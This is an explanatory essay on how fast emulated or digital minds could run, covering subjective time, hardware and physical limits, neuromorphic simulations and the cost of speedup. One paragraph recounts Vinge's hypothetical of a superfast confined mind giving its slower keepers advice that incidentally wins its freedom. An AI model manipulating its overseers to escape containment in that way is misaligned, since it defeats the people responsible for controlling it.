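# The Subjective Speed of Digital Minds: Faster Hardware, Subjective Time and the Cost of Speedup

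## What does it mean for a mind to run faster?

A mind's subjective speed is the amount of mental life it gets through in a given amount of clock time. It barely varies among humans, since all human brains work at roughly the same pace. But a mind that ran as a computer program would reach the same thoughts sooner on a faster machine, and might in principle live through many subjective years in one calendar year. Writers on artificial intelligence took an interest in this possibility from the 1980s onward, mostly because of what such a fast mind could get done. Philosophers have since asked how much the extra years would be worth to the mind that lived them, and what they would cost.

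### Digital minds and emulations

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) defines a digital mind as a mind that runs on a computer. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, use the term more narrowly, for computer systems capable of subjective experience, and questions about well-being call for this narrower sense. Arguments about the worth of subjective years depend on computers being able to have experiences, so what follows assumes that they can. This assumption is disputed, but the 67 people with relevant expertise whom Caviola and Saad surveyed gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, though the sample probably leaned towards people who already took the idea seriously.

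The easiest digital mind to reason about is an emulation, often called an upload, which is a software copy of the working structure of a particular brain. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) describes making one in three steps. First, technicians scan a brain in very fine detail, perhaps slicing it thin and destroying it in the process. Next, they combine the resulting map of neurons and connections with neuroscientific theory of how each type of neuron and synapse computes. Finally, a powerful computer runs the whole structure, and the emulation either inhabits a virtual world or controls a robotic body.

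*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for emulating a brain than for simulating one. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only match its outputs. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduce some specific behaviours, whole-brain models of the fruit fly reproduce known circuit dynamics, and the simulations that approach human scale use simplified biophysics.

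Emulations are useful for thinking about speed because each can be compared with the brain it copies. If an emulation goes through the same steps as that brain in the same order, its relative speed is a simple ratio. A digital mind designed from scratch has no original, so its speed is harder to compare with a human's.

### Two clocks

Wall-clock time, or objective time, is what an ordinary clock beside the hardware measures. Subjective time is the amount of mental life that takes place. The speedup, *k*, is how many times faster than a biological human the mind runs, and for an emulation it links the two:

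subjective time = *k* × wall-clock time

Sotala points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Philosophers usually discuss far larger speedups.

| Speedup *k* | One second outside lasts, inside | One subjective year takes, outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 1 year |
| 2 | 2 seconds | 6 months |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | about 8.8 hours |
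| 10,000 | about 2.8 hours | about 53 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | about 11.6 days | about 31.6 seconds |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give an example with *k* = 1,000, where one second outside is 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for the emulation. Somebody drops a coffee mug in front of the camera through which the emulation watches the physical world, and the emulation finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails while watching the mug drift towards the floor. A mug takes a little under half a second to fall one metre, so the emulation would have about seven and a half minutes. Bostrom reused the scene at *k* = 10,000 in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan (2024) reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. In this version a teacup falls, and the observer has time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Bostrom allows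 several hours for the fall, but a drop of one metre would last only about an hour and a quarter.

At a speedup of *k* = 1,000,000, a subjective year passes in about 31 seconds and a subjective millennium in about 8.8 hours. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a slightly lower figure of eight and a half hours for the millennium.

The mug looks slow because the emulation and the physical world run at different rates. If the emulation were in a virtual room with the same speedup, a virtual mug would appear to fall at the ordinary pace. A fast mind need not notice anything odd about its own time. Mogensen observes in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) that time will surely seem to pass neither quickly nor slowly to a mind that perceives the world in the way normal for it.

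Subjective time in this sense is different from a person's impression of how much time has passed. Someone who thinks it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two has still lived through as much subjective time as everyone else in the room. Racing thoughts on stimulants can make it seem that more time has passed, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that even cocaine changes the speed of the brain's basic computations very much. They think it more likely makes the brain flicker from thought to thought, spending less subjective time on each of a larger number of thoughts.

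Mogensen adds the case of a person whose pain lasts six minutes, but who believes throughout and ever after that it lasted no more than five. The belief makes the person no better off. Mogensen calls such beliefs judged duration and contrasts them with felt duration, which is how long an experience feels while someone is having it. Multiplying by *k* gives an amount of mental life, but it does not determine whether an emulation at *k* = 1,000 would also have a thousand times the felt duration.

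### Faster, longer, more numerous, cleverer

An emulation can live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year by running at *k* = 1,000, or in 1,000 calendar years by running at human speed. A thousand copies running in parallel at human speed for one year also live a total of 1,000 subjective years, but those years are divided among different minds, or at least different instances of one mind.

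Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, treat copying and speed separately, noting that the gains from speed can go to individuals who already exist and have so far run more slowly. This matters on person-affecting views in ethics, which are concerned with how things go for particular people and give little or no weight to creating new happy ones. Someone with such a view could care little about creating a thousand new copies and still care a good deal about giving an existing mind a thousand more subjective years.

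Figures for the speed of AI workers often combine these things. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with 200,000 automated researchers, each 50 times faster than a human. They say the 50 includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination. Without the factor of three, the figure is about 17, and the speedup in the sense of *k* would be lower still.

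Speed is also distinct from intelligence. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, treats the two as conceptually independent, so a mind that only gets faster does not become more intelligent. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, made a similar point by asking whether a thousand years of dog life, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not. But those years might still be worth a lot to the dog, which is one reason to separate questions about well-being from questions about ability.

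*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, uses the analogy of a better baker, who may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes. Extra resources do not always make baking faster, because some of the work is serial, meaning that each step must wait for the one before. Somebody has to mix the batter before baking it, and bake the cake before icing it. Weighing ingredients and chopping nuts is parallel work, because several people can do it at once.

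Suppose a cake takes an hour to make, including fifteen minutes of weighing and chopping. A hundred bakers could cut those fifteen minutes to a few seconds, but the cake would still take three quarters of an hour. They could, however, make a hundred cakes in an hour. Amdahl's law, which Sotala applies to digital minds, generalizes this. If a fraction *f* of a job can be done in parallel, then *n* processors finish it 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as one. For the cake, *f* is a quarter, so no number of bakers can make it more than one and a third times as fast as one baker.

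Vast numbers of neurons in a brain are active at once, so a computer could divide each moment's work among many processors. But it can't compute the next moment until that work is done, so serial speed, the rate at which a machine completes steps that must follow one another, limits *k*. Sotala suggests that extra parallel power might instead go into something like a larger working memory, which would tend to make the mind cleverer rather than faster.

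### From Vinge's fast prisoner to the price of a subjective year

Early speculation about fast minds focused on what they could do. Chalmers traces the "speed explosion" to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of research, and the researchers run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to four years. Physical limits would interrupt the series.

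Vinge wanted to know whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that incidentally led to freedom within some years of the prisoner's own time. Vinge called this human-like but very fast mind "weak superhumanity"; Bostrom and Yudkowsky call it "weak superintelligence." He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a millionfold speedup, each of those weeks would hold about 19,000 subjective years. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than a faster clock, and Vinge expected it to matter more.

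Bostrom and Yudkowsky brought the subject into ethics by asking whether objective or subjective duration should count when the length of an experience matters morally. Shulman and Bostrom then connected that question to the economic question of how much more life a mind gets for the money it must spend on faster hardware.

### Shulman and Bostrom's argument

Shulman and Bostrom argue that running faster is one of several ways a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary, their term for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

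1. Computer hardware can run digital minds at large speedups. Shulman and Bostrom think speedups of at least thousands likely for minds with humanlike capabilities, and millions possible, given enough hardware. This depends on why a computer could run a mind so much faster than a brain, and so on how circuits compare with neurons.
2. Subjective time, not wall-clock time, is the correct measure of the well-being that someone gains from extended life. To assess this, one has to know what subjective duration is, whether it allows comparison between minds, and whether the same life is worth as much when it runs faster.
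3. A digital mind can buy speed by paying for more hardware, and at low speeds the cost is near-linear, so that twice the speed costs about twice as much. Closer to the limits of technology, each further increment costs more. The evidence to look for is what it costs to run a mind faster, and what speed costs in today's language models.
4. An individual digital mind can therefore get far more subjective life-years per dollar from its wealth than a human usually can. How much this matters depends on how near-linear cost changes what wealth can buy, how fast digital minds would choose to run, and how laws and claims on resources should count time.

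Suppose, for illustration, that a year of hardware costs $1,000 at human speed. A digital mind that spends $1 million a year can then live about 1,000 subjective years in each calendar year, provided that cost stays nearly proportional to speed up to that point. Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) estimates that cost is proportional to speed up to about a million times human speed. A human who spends a thousand times as much as a neighbour lives more comfortably and perhaps somewhat longer, but still experiences only one year per calendar year. When cost is near-linear, each extra dollar buys the digital mind about as much life as the one before, whereas a human gets diminishing returns.

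Shulman and Bostrom give the least support for the second step. They cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who state the principle but say they do not argue for it. Mogensen reads Shulman and Bostrom as relying on an intuition that felt duration is the proper measure of good and bad experiences, and he thinks this intuition is mistaken. Caviola and Saad's survey found a related doubt that, if welfare scales with objective duration, packing more experience into a calendar year does not raise a digital mind's capacity for welfare. A fast mind would still finish its work early, but paying for speed would no longer increase well-being.

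Shulman and Bostrom's broader case could still hold. They also discuss other routes to super-beneficiaries, including cheap copying, a lower cost of living and more intense pleasures, and they argue that having many routes makes it more likely that at least one will succeed. But when Caviola and Saad asked survey respondents what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity, the median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. To pass that mark by speed alone, a mind with otherwise human capacities would need a *k* above 1,000, which is roughly where Shulman and Bostrom's range of likely speedups begins.

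## Why could a computer run a mind thousands or millions of times faster than a brain?

The case for such large speedups starts with the fact that the parts of a brain work much more slowly than the parts of a computer. Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a neuron in the cortex sends up to about ten spikes a second. Some types of neuron can reach several hundred a second in short bursts. The clock of a good commercial processor ticks about five billion times a second.

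Signals also travel slowly in a brain. In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson writes that nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards move at about half the speed of light. He adds that a neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react to its inputs, whereas the fastest circuits known in 2010 could switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second.

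| | Brain | Electronics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events per second | about 10 spikes | about 5 billion clock ticks | about 500 million |
| Signal speed | 0.5 to 120 m/s | about 150 million m/s | 1 million to 300 million |
| Fastest reaction | about 20 milliseconds | about 1.5 picoseconds | about 10 billion |

### From clock rate to speedup

None of these ratios is the speedup of a digital mind, because a processor does very little in one clock tick; it might add a few numbers. To update one simulated neuron, a program has to collect the spikes that have arrived, adjust the neuron's voltage, compare the voltage with a threshold and, if the neuron fires, send a spike to thousands of other neurons. On most machines, each circuit also has to do this for many neurons in turn.

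A fruit fly simulation shows how much of a chip's speed advantage over neurons can be lost when its circuits must each simulate many neurons. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) ran a model of the fly's whole central nervous system, 166,700 neurons, on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The chip's clock ticks 80 million times a second, 8 million times the rate of a neuron firing ten times a second. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of fly time, so to keep up with a living fly, the chip must finish each step in 8,000 ticks. Its 42 parallel lanes each update about 4,000 neurons, which leaves about two ticks per neuron, and the chip must also deliver all the spikes within the same 8,000 ticks. On average, the simulation runs at about 1.15 times real time.

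Hanson therefore asks how many circuit cycles a parallel program would need to emulate the firing of one neuron. If it needed 10,000 cycles on the fastest circuits, an emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks 10,000 cycles are enough for quite a complex program, and concludes that speedups of at least a million seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough. But those circuits switch far faster than the clock of any processor on sale. At five billion cycles a second, 10,000 cycles take two microseconds, and the same calculation gives a speedup of 10,000.

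### The time budget for one update

A brain changes continuously, but most simulations divide its activity into short steps, as a film divides motion into frames. In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) compare simulations of one patch of cortex and note that such programs update the model at least every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. Nobody knows whether an emulation of a person would need steps that short. The timing of cortical spikes is precise to less than a millisecond, and steps much longer than 0.1 milliseconds would lose some of that precision. An emulation that tracked molecules might need even shorter steps.

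Taking 0.1 milliseconds as the step, the time available for each update is 0.1 milliseconds divided by *k*.

| Speedup *k* | Time for one update | Ticks of a 5 GHz clock | Distance light travels meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 microseconds | 500,000 | 30 km |
| 100 | 1 microsecond | 5,000 | 300 m |
| 1,000 | 100 nanoseconds | 500 | 30 m |
| 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds | 50 | 3 m |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 nanoseconds | half a tick | 3 cm |

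An ordinary processor has 500 ticks for each update at a speedup of *k* = 1,000, which is tight but allows useful computation, and only half a tick at *k* = 1,000,000. A millionfold speedup with this step size would need circuits like those Hanson describes, which could switch about 67 times in 0.1 nanoseconds.

At *k* = 1,000,000, a simulation step of 0.1 milliseconds must finish in 0.1 nanoseconds, and light travels only three centimetres in that time. The hardware can still be larger than a few centimetres across, because not every neuron has to receive signals from every other neuron within one step. A spike travelling at ten metres per second along a ten-centimetre fibre takes ten milliseconds to arrive, which is a hundred steps. The emulation would have ten nanoseconds to deliver that spike, long enough for light to travel three metres. Hardware for distant regions could therefore sit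 a metre or more apart, as long as the hardware for neighbouring neurons stayed close together.

Programmers already exploit these delays. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated a network the size of a human brain on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A spike travelling between parts of the machine had an average of 75.7 steps to arrive, with a range of 1 to 354. Their program first sends the spikes that are due immediately. It then uses spare communication capacity to send later ones early, and the receiving processor holds each spike until the step when it is due. The program also stops processors from sorting through spikes they don't need. Together these changes improved the performance of the whole simulation by 59% to 262% over standard communication routines.

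### Parallel work and the longest chain

A brain does most of its work in parallel, with few steps in sequence. If each neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, a person who recognizes a face in half a second has time for a chain of at most about 25 neurons, each reacting to the one before, while billions of others are active at the same time. This parallel work suits a computer well. Within one step of a simulation, each neuron's update depends only on its previous state and the spikes due to arrive, so each neuron could have its own processor.

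Dividing the work this way makes an emulation far faster. Suppose a single processor ran a whole human brain, taking one nanosecond to update a neuron and one nanosecond to deliver a spike across a synapse, the junction between two neurons. With 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, each synapse carrying about eight spikes a second, one step of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time would take nearly three minutes to run, and one second of brain time would take 19 days. If 86 billion processors shared the work evenly, each step would take about two nanoseconds, and the emulation could run at around *k* = 50,000.

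That figure leaves out any work that processors cannot share, which is what limits the gain under Amdahl's law. The law compares many processors with one, whereas *k* compares a machine with a brain, so here it is easier to write the law in units of time. Let Δ*t* be the brain time that one update covers, *n* the number of processors, *s* the time the machine spends on work that it must do in sequence, and *p* the time that a single processor would spend on the rest. Then

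*k* = Δ*t* / (*s* + *p*/*n*)

Adding processors shrinks *p*/*n* towards zero but doesn't change *s*, so *k* can never exceed Δ*t*/*s*. This limit depends on the longest chain of dependent operations in each update, including the time signals spend travelling between them.

Present machines reach this limit at low speedups. A simulation on a graphics processor (GPU) has to launch several small programs for each step, and Senk and colleagues cite a minimum of 2.5 microseconds per launch on one machine. One popular simulator needs four launches per step, so *s* is at least ten microseconds and *k* can't exceed about ten, however many processors the chip contains. Networks between computers also limit *k*. At *k* = 100 each update has to finish within one microsecond, but a message takes about half a microsecond to cross a modern high-speed link and five microseconds to cross an older one.

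These delays occur in machines built for other purposes, and better designs could remove much of them. But extra hardware more readily allows a bigger simulation than a faster one. Sotala cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that the parallel part of a problem usually grows as people add data, while the serial part stays about the same. Feng and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they increased the number of LineShine's nodes, its constituent computers, from 144 to 18,432 and enlarged the network in proportion, the computing time stayed nearly constant. Adding nodes without enlarging the network also made the simulation faster, though speed rose somewhat less than the number of nodes. For a whole brain, four times as many nodes ran the simulation about 3.8 times as fast. For half a brain, eight times as many nodes ran it only about 5.7 times as fast, because the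 processors had too little computation left to keep them busy while messages travelled between nodes.

### The fastest simulations so far

The longest-running competition over simulation speed uses a model of the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When researchers proposed the model in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. In 2019 SpiNNaker, a machine built from large numbers of low-power processors, ran it in real time. By 2023 a single gaming GPU had run it 3.7 times faster than real time, and a cluster of 35 FPGA boards with a custom network had run it 20 times faster. Senk and colleagues point out that ordinary processors take longer just to exchange messages than that cluster takes for its entire run.

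Senk and colleagues expect that specialized digital hardware could reach 100 times real time if manufacturers built it with newer chip-making processes. They doubt that conventional processors will pass even 10 times real time without much better algorithms.

Analogue hardware can already run artificial neurons much faster than biological ones. BrainScaleS, a system developed by European research projects, has a separate electronic circuit for each neuron. The circuit's voltage follows the same kind of equation as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so the system doesn't have to calculate it step by step, and it changes far more quickly. According to *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026), one silicon wafer holds up to 200,000 of these neurons and runs at a nominal 10,000 times biological speed. At that speed, an hour of neural activity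 would take about a third of a second.

This is the best evidence that electronics can reproduce neuron-like behaviour thousands of times faster than tissue, but so far only a scaled-down version of the cortical patch fits on the wafer. The circuits also run continuously, so one circuit can't simulate several neurons in turn, and a network twice as large needs twice as many circuits. Its successor, BrainScaleS-2, runs about 1,000 times faster than biology. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (2025) describes a way to connect at least 120 of these chips and identifies the delay between them as the most important thing to improve. At this speed, a delay of one microsecond is a millisecond of the network's own time.

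The cortical patch has the right number of neurons and synapses, but its designers set the connections by statistical rules, whereas the fly simulations use wiring traced in real flies. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) simulated a fly brain of about 140,000 neurons on 12 of Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips, whose design imitates nervous tissue. Ye, whose single-chip version followed in October 2026, lists their system's speed as between 18 times faster and about six times slower than real time, depending on how active the network is. Ye's own system also slows down when the network is busy, and it fell about 8% short of real time when its input was a continuous bright image.

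If an emulation behaved the same way, its speedup would vary with what its brain was doing, unless it had enough spare hardware for the busiest moments.

Simulations of more than a small patch of a mammal's brain run slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues ran a model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time on 32 GPUs. In November 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. They divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments, so the model captured some of what happens inside the cell. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that it ran at worst 32 times slower than real time, and that simulations this detailed are often thousands of times slower.

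The fastest published speed for a simulation at the scale of a human brain comes from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a model with 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when neurons fired seven times a second on average, and nearly 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) reports that the system used 14,012 GPUs, all of which had to wait for the slowest one. Feng and colleagues' simulation of September 2026 had the same number of neurons but about twice as many synapses, and ran on 11.2 million processor cores. They report the running time but not how much brain time it covered.

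| Simulation | Reported | Neurons | Speed relative to biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of cortex, 35 FPGA boards | 2023 | 77,000 | 20 |
| Fly brain, 12 Loihi 2 chips | 2025 | 140,000 | 0.17 to 18 |
| Fly nervous system, one FPGA | 2026 | 166,700 | 1.15 on average |
| BrainScaleS, one wafer | 2026 | up to 200,000 | 10,000 (nominal) |
| Macaque visual areas, 32 GPUs | 2025 | 4.13 million | about 1/15 |
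| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 2025 | nearly 10 million | 1/32 |
| Human-scale network, 14,012 GPUs | 2023 | 86 billion | 1/65 to 1/119 |
| Human-scale network, LineShine | 2026 | 86 billion | not reported |

### The distance to a human brain

None of these systems is both fast and large. To reach *k* = 1,000, the 2023 human-scale simulation would have to run 65,000 times faster than it did. BrainScaleS already runs fast enough, but it would need 430,000 wafers to provide a circuit for every neuron in a human brain, and nobody has shown that so many wafers could exchange spikes quickly enough to maintain that speed.

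None of the human-scale networks emulates a particular person. Feng and colleagues estimated the density of connections from brain scans and drew the strengths of individual synapses at random. They kept those strengths fixed because they judged that biologists know too little about how synapses change to model it across the whole brain. A person whose synapses were frozen would presumably form no lasting memories. Adding learning would slow a simulation down, and Senk and colleagues warn that this is true even for the small cortical patch.

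Learning would also rule out some of the methods that make large simulations practical. Feng and colleagues show that a program can regenerate synapses from a random seed whenever it needs them, instead of storing them. Combined with a more compact index, this cuts memory use to about 22% of the original. Regeneration works when only the statistics of the wiring matter, but an emulation would have to store the particular synapses that hold one person's memories and habits. Wang and colleagues estimate that the strengths of a human brain's synapses alone would take up about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, assuming a quadrillion synapses.

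The main obstacles are therefore storing a brain and moving its signals, and faster arithmetic would do little to remove them. Zanichelli and colleagues also name memory capacity and the bandwidth between processors as the chief hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. Sending spikes individually would use a supercomputer's links inefficiently, because the links work best with packets of several kilobytes. The average message in Feng and colleagues' simulation would be only 357 bytes long if sent by itself, and would use about 4% of a link's capacity. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, an even larger obstacle is the shortage of data that match a brain's structure to its activity. Faster hardware would not solve that problem, because it would only run a poor model more quickly.

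Simulated networks have still grown quickly in size. Golosio and colleagues project that their method could fit 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany. That neuron count is close to the 21 billion that GeekWire reports for the human cortex, but the projection covers only whether the network would fit, not how fast it would run.

### Physical limits

*There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) reviews the limits on computing and finds that present computers are far from the maximum processing speed that physics allows. Communication has less room to improve, because signals already travel at close to the highest possible speed.

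The most general limit on processing speed comes from quantum mechanics. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least *h*/(4*E*) of time to change into a fully distinguishable state, where *h* is Planck's constant. A system with one joule of energy could therefore in principle make about 6 × 10³³ such changes a second, though nobody knows how to build a computer that comes near that rate.

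Switches made of single molecules give a more realistic upper limit. Chemical energies are typically about one to a few electronvolts, and at one electronvolt the same formula gives a minimum switching time of about a femtosecond, or 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. A molecular switch could then make at most about 10¹⁵ transitions a second, some 200,000 times the rate of a five-gigahertz clock. If updating a neuron took a chain of 1,000 transitions, a step simulating 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity would take one picosecond, and *k* could reach 100,000,000 if processing speed were the only limit.

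The speed of light would limit such a mind's speed well before that, unless its hardware were tiny. Signals on circuit boards already move at about half the speed of light, so faster materials could at most double their speed. Any further reduction in delay would have to come from shorter distances. On Hanson's figures, electronic signals are about 1.25 million times faster than the fastest nerve fibres, so a machine the size of a brain could reproduce the timing of those fibres up to a speedup of about 1.25 million. Hanson's higher ratio of 300 million applies only to the slowest fibres. At that speedup, a brain-sized machine would deliver the fast fibres' signals too late, and the emulation would no longer go through the same steps as the original brain.

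The limit falls as the machine gets larger. A machine ten times as wide as a brain could reach a speedup of about 125,000, and one a tenth as wide could reach 12.5 million. To run at *k* = 100,000,000, a machine would have to be about one-eightieth the size of a brain in each dimension, or roughly two millimetres long.

Today's human-scale simulations run on supercomputers, where distances are much greater and every switch adds delay. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds per hop, which caps *k* at about 9,300 for a nerve delay of ten milliseconds. The cap falls to about 93 for neurons whose signals must reach each other within 0.1 milliseconds, so running them faster would require putting them on the same node, or preferably the same chip. Higher speeds require packing the same work into much less space, where heat is harder to remove and each further increase in speed costs more.

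## What does it cost to run a mind faster?

Hanson argues that the cost of running an emulation should be nearly proportional to its speed over a wide range, because so much of a brain's work happens in parallel. If 1,000 processors take an hour to compute an hour of a brain's activity, 2,000 processors could do it in about half an hour. The emulation then runs about twice as fast, but an hour of its mental life still takes about 1,000 processor-hours and about the same amount of electricity. Whoever rents the hardware pays twice as much per calendar year for about twice as much subjective time.

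Hanson uses "top cheap speed" to mean the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. *Scales* puts it at a million times human speed or more, but possibly lower if energy and cooling are expensive. Hanson's summary of *The Age of Em* extends the proportional range down to probably a millionth of human speed or less. Above the top cheap speed, Hanson expects each 1% of extra speed to add more than 1% to the cost, and the premium to grow without limit as speed approaches a maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

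Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson for the claim that cost rises nearly linearly with speed, and make no calculation of their own. They claim less than he does, only that cost stays near-linear up to substantially superhuman speeds. Their claim would hold even if cost stayed near-linear only up to a few thousand times human speed.

Large brain simulations partly support the claim. In tests described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, running time fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of GPUs. Scaling was somewhat less efficient in Feng and colleagues' tests on LineShine. Simulating each second of brain time took about 5% more total machine time when a whole brain ran on four times as many nodes, and 40% more when half a brain ran on eight times as many.

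### A simple model

Suppose that storing a mind costs *m* dollars per calendar year and that processing costs *h* dollars per calendar year at human speed. Storage costs the same however fast the mind runs, while the cost of processing rises with speed. At a speedup of *k*,

cost per calendar year = *m* + *hk*

The mind lives through *k* subjective years in that time, so

cost per subjective year = *m*/*k* + *h*

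The table uses made-up prices of $100 for *m* and $900 for *h*.

| Speedup *k* | Cost per calendar year | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,900 | $950 |
| 10 | $9,100 | $910 |
| 100 | $90,100 | $901 |
| 1,000 | $900,100 | $900.10 |

Raising *k* from 1 to 2 less than doubles the total cost, because the cost of storage stays the same. By *k* = 100, storage is about a thousandth of the total, and a subjective year costs almost exactly *h* from there until the end of the linear range.

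Nobody knows the values of *m* and *h*, which depend on how much memory and computation a brain needs. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, recalls Hanson asking for rough figures while finishing *The Age of Em*. Zanichelli and colleagues quote estimates from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom that range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain, depending on how much biological detail an emulation needs. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and such machines typically cost $600 million. If the owner spreads that price over five years and the lowest estimate is right, El Capitan could provide up to 1,740 subjective years per calendar year at about $69,000 each, before electricity. If a brain needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, each subjective year would cost about $69 million. At the highest estimate, one mind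 at human speed would need more than 500 billion El Capitans. Near-linear cost keeps the price of a subjective year from rising with speed, but that price could still be enormous.

Better software could lower *h* considerably. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse at every step, even when nothing has happened there. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating only when a spike arrives would cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude, though the reduction is smaller in large networks that fire often.

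Memory may be a stronger reason to run minds fast than the made-up prices suggest. The roadmap's lowest storage estimate is 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 625 terabytes, per mind, and El Capitan has about 5,400 terabytes of fast memory, enough for eight minds. If each needed only 10¹⁵ operations per second at human speed, all eight would use less than half a per cent of the machine's processing capacity. Each could run at more than *k* = 200, if its work could be divided perfectly among the processors, at little extra cost beyond electricity. A machine designed for slower minds would have more memory and fewer processors.

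### When extra processors stop helping

The model needs a correction for work that processors cannot share, which caps an emulation's speed at some maximum, *k*max. As the emulation approaches that maximum, its processors spend more and more of their time waiting. If a waiting processor costs as much as a busy one, Amdahl's law gives

processing cost per subjective year = *h* / (1 − *k*/*k*max)

| Speed as a share of *k*max | Average cost of a subjective year | Cost of one more subjective year |
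|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01*h* | 1.02*h* |
| 10% | 1.11*h* | 1.23*h* |
| 50% | 2*h* | 4*h* |
| 90% | 10*h* | 100*h* |

If "nearly proportional" allows a premium of about 10%, the top cheap speed is roughly a tenth of the maximum. The GPU simulator whose program launches limit it to about *k* = 10 would therefore have a top cheap speed of about *k* = 1, which is human speed. A top cheap speed of a million times human speed would need a maximum of around ten million times.

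Hanson's calculation from 10,000 cycles per neuron avoids this problem by ignoring shared delays and assuming that all the neurons' programs run in parallel. Under these assumptions, cost stays proportional to speed until every neuron has its own processor, after which adding processors gives no more speed.

The correction may still be too optimistic, because it treats the unshared work as fixed, and communication can increase as the machine gets larger. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) divides each cycle of a simulation into updating the neurons, delivering spikes to their targets, and communication, which passes spikes between the processes that run the program. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (2021) reports timings for the standard patch of cortex, which a single node could already run in real time.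 With more nodes, there was little computation left to share, and communication took up most of the running time. Communication time also increased with the number of nodes. A different communication algorithm reduced it significantly, so the software was part of the problem.

Memory causes a similar delay, because a processor must fetch a synapse's strength before it can apply a spike. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has grown 3-fold, the speed at which chips read memory 1.6-fold, and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to about 59,000-fold for processing, 110-fold for memory and 29-fold for links. In the *Variations* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson likewise expects parallel computing to keep falling in price faster than serial computing, and communication to become more expensive relative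 to memory and computation. Subjective years would then get cheaper much faster than the top cheap speed rose.

### Faster clocks

A mind can also gain speed from the same number of processors if their clocks tick faster. Nobody has to divide the work any further, but each operation uses more energy. The power that a chip uses for switching is roughly

power = *C* × *V*² × *f*

where *C* is the electrical capacitance that the chip charges and discharges, *V* is the voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. At a fixed voltage, doubling the frequency would double the power and leave the energy per operation unchanged. But transistors generally need a higher voltage to switch faster. If voltage rises in proportion to frequency, power rises with the cube of frequency and energy per operation with its square. A clock 10% faster then uses 33% more power and 21% more energy per operation. Doubling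 the clock would take eight times the power, and each operation would use four times the energy.

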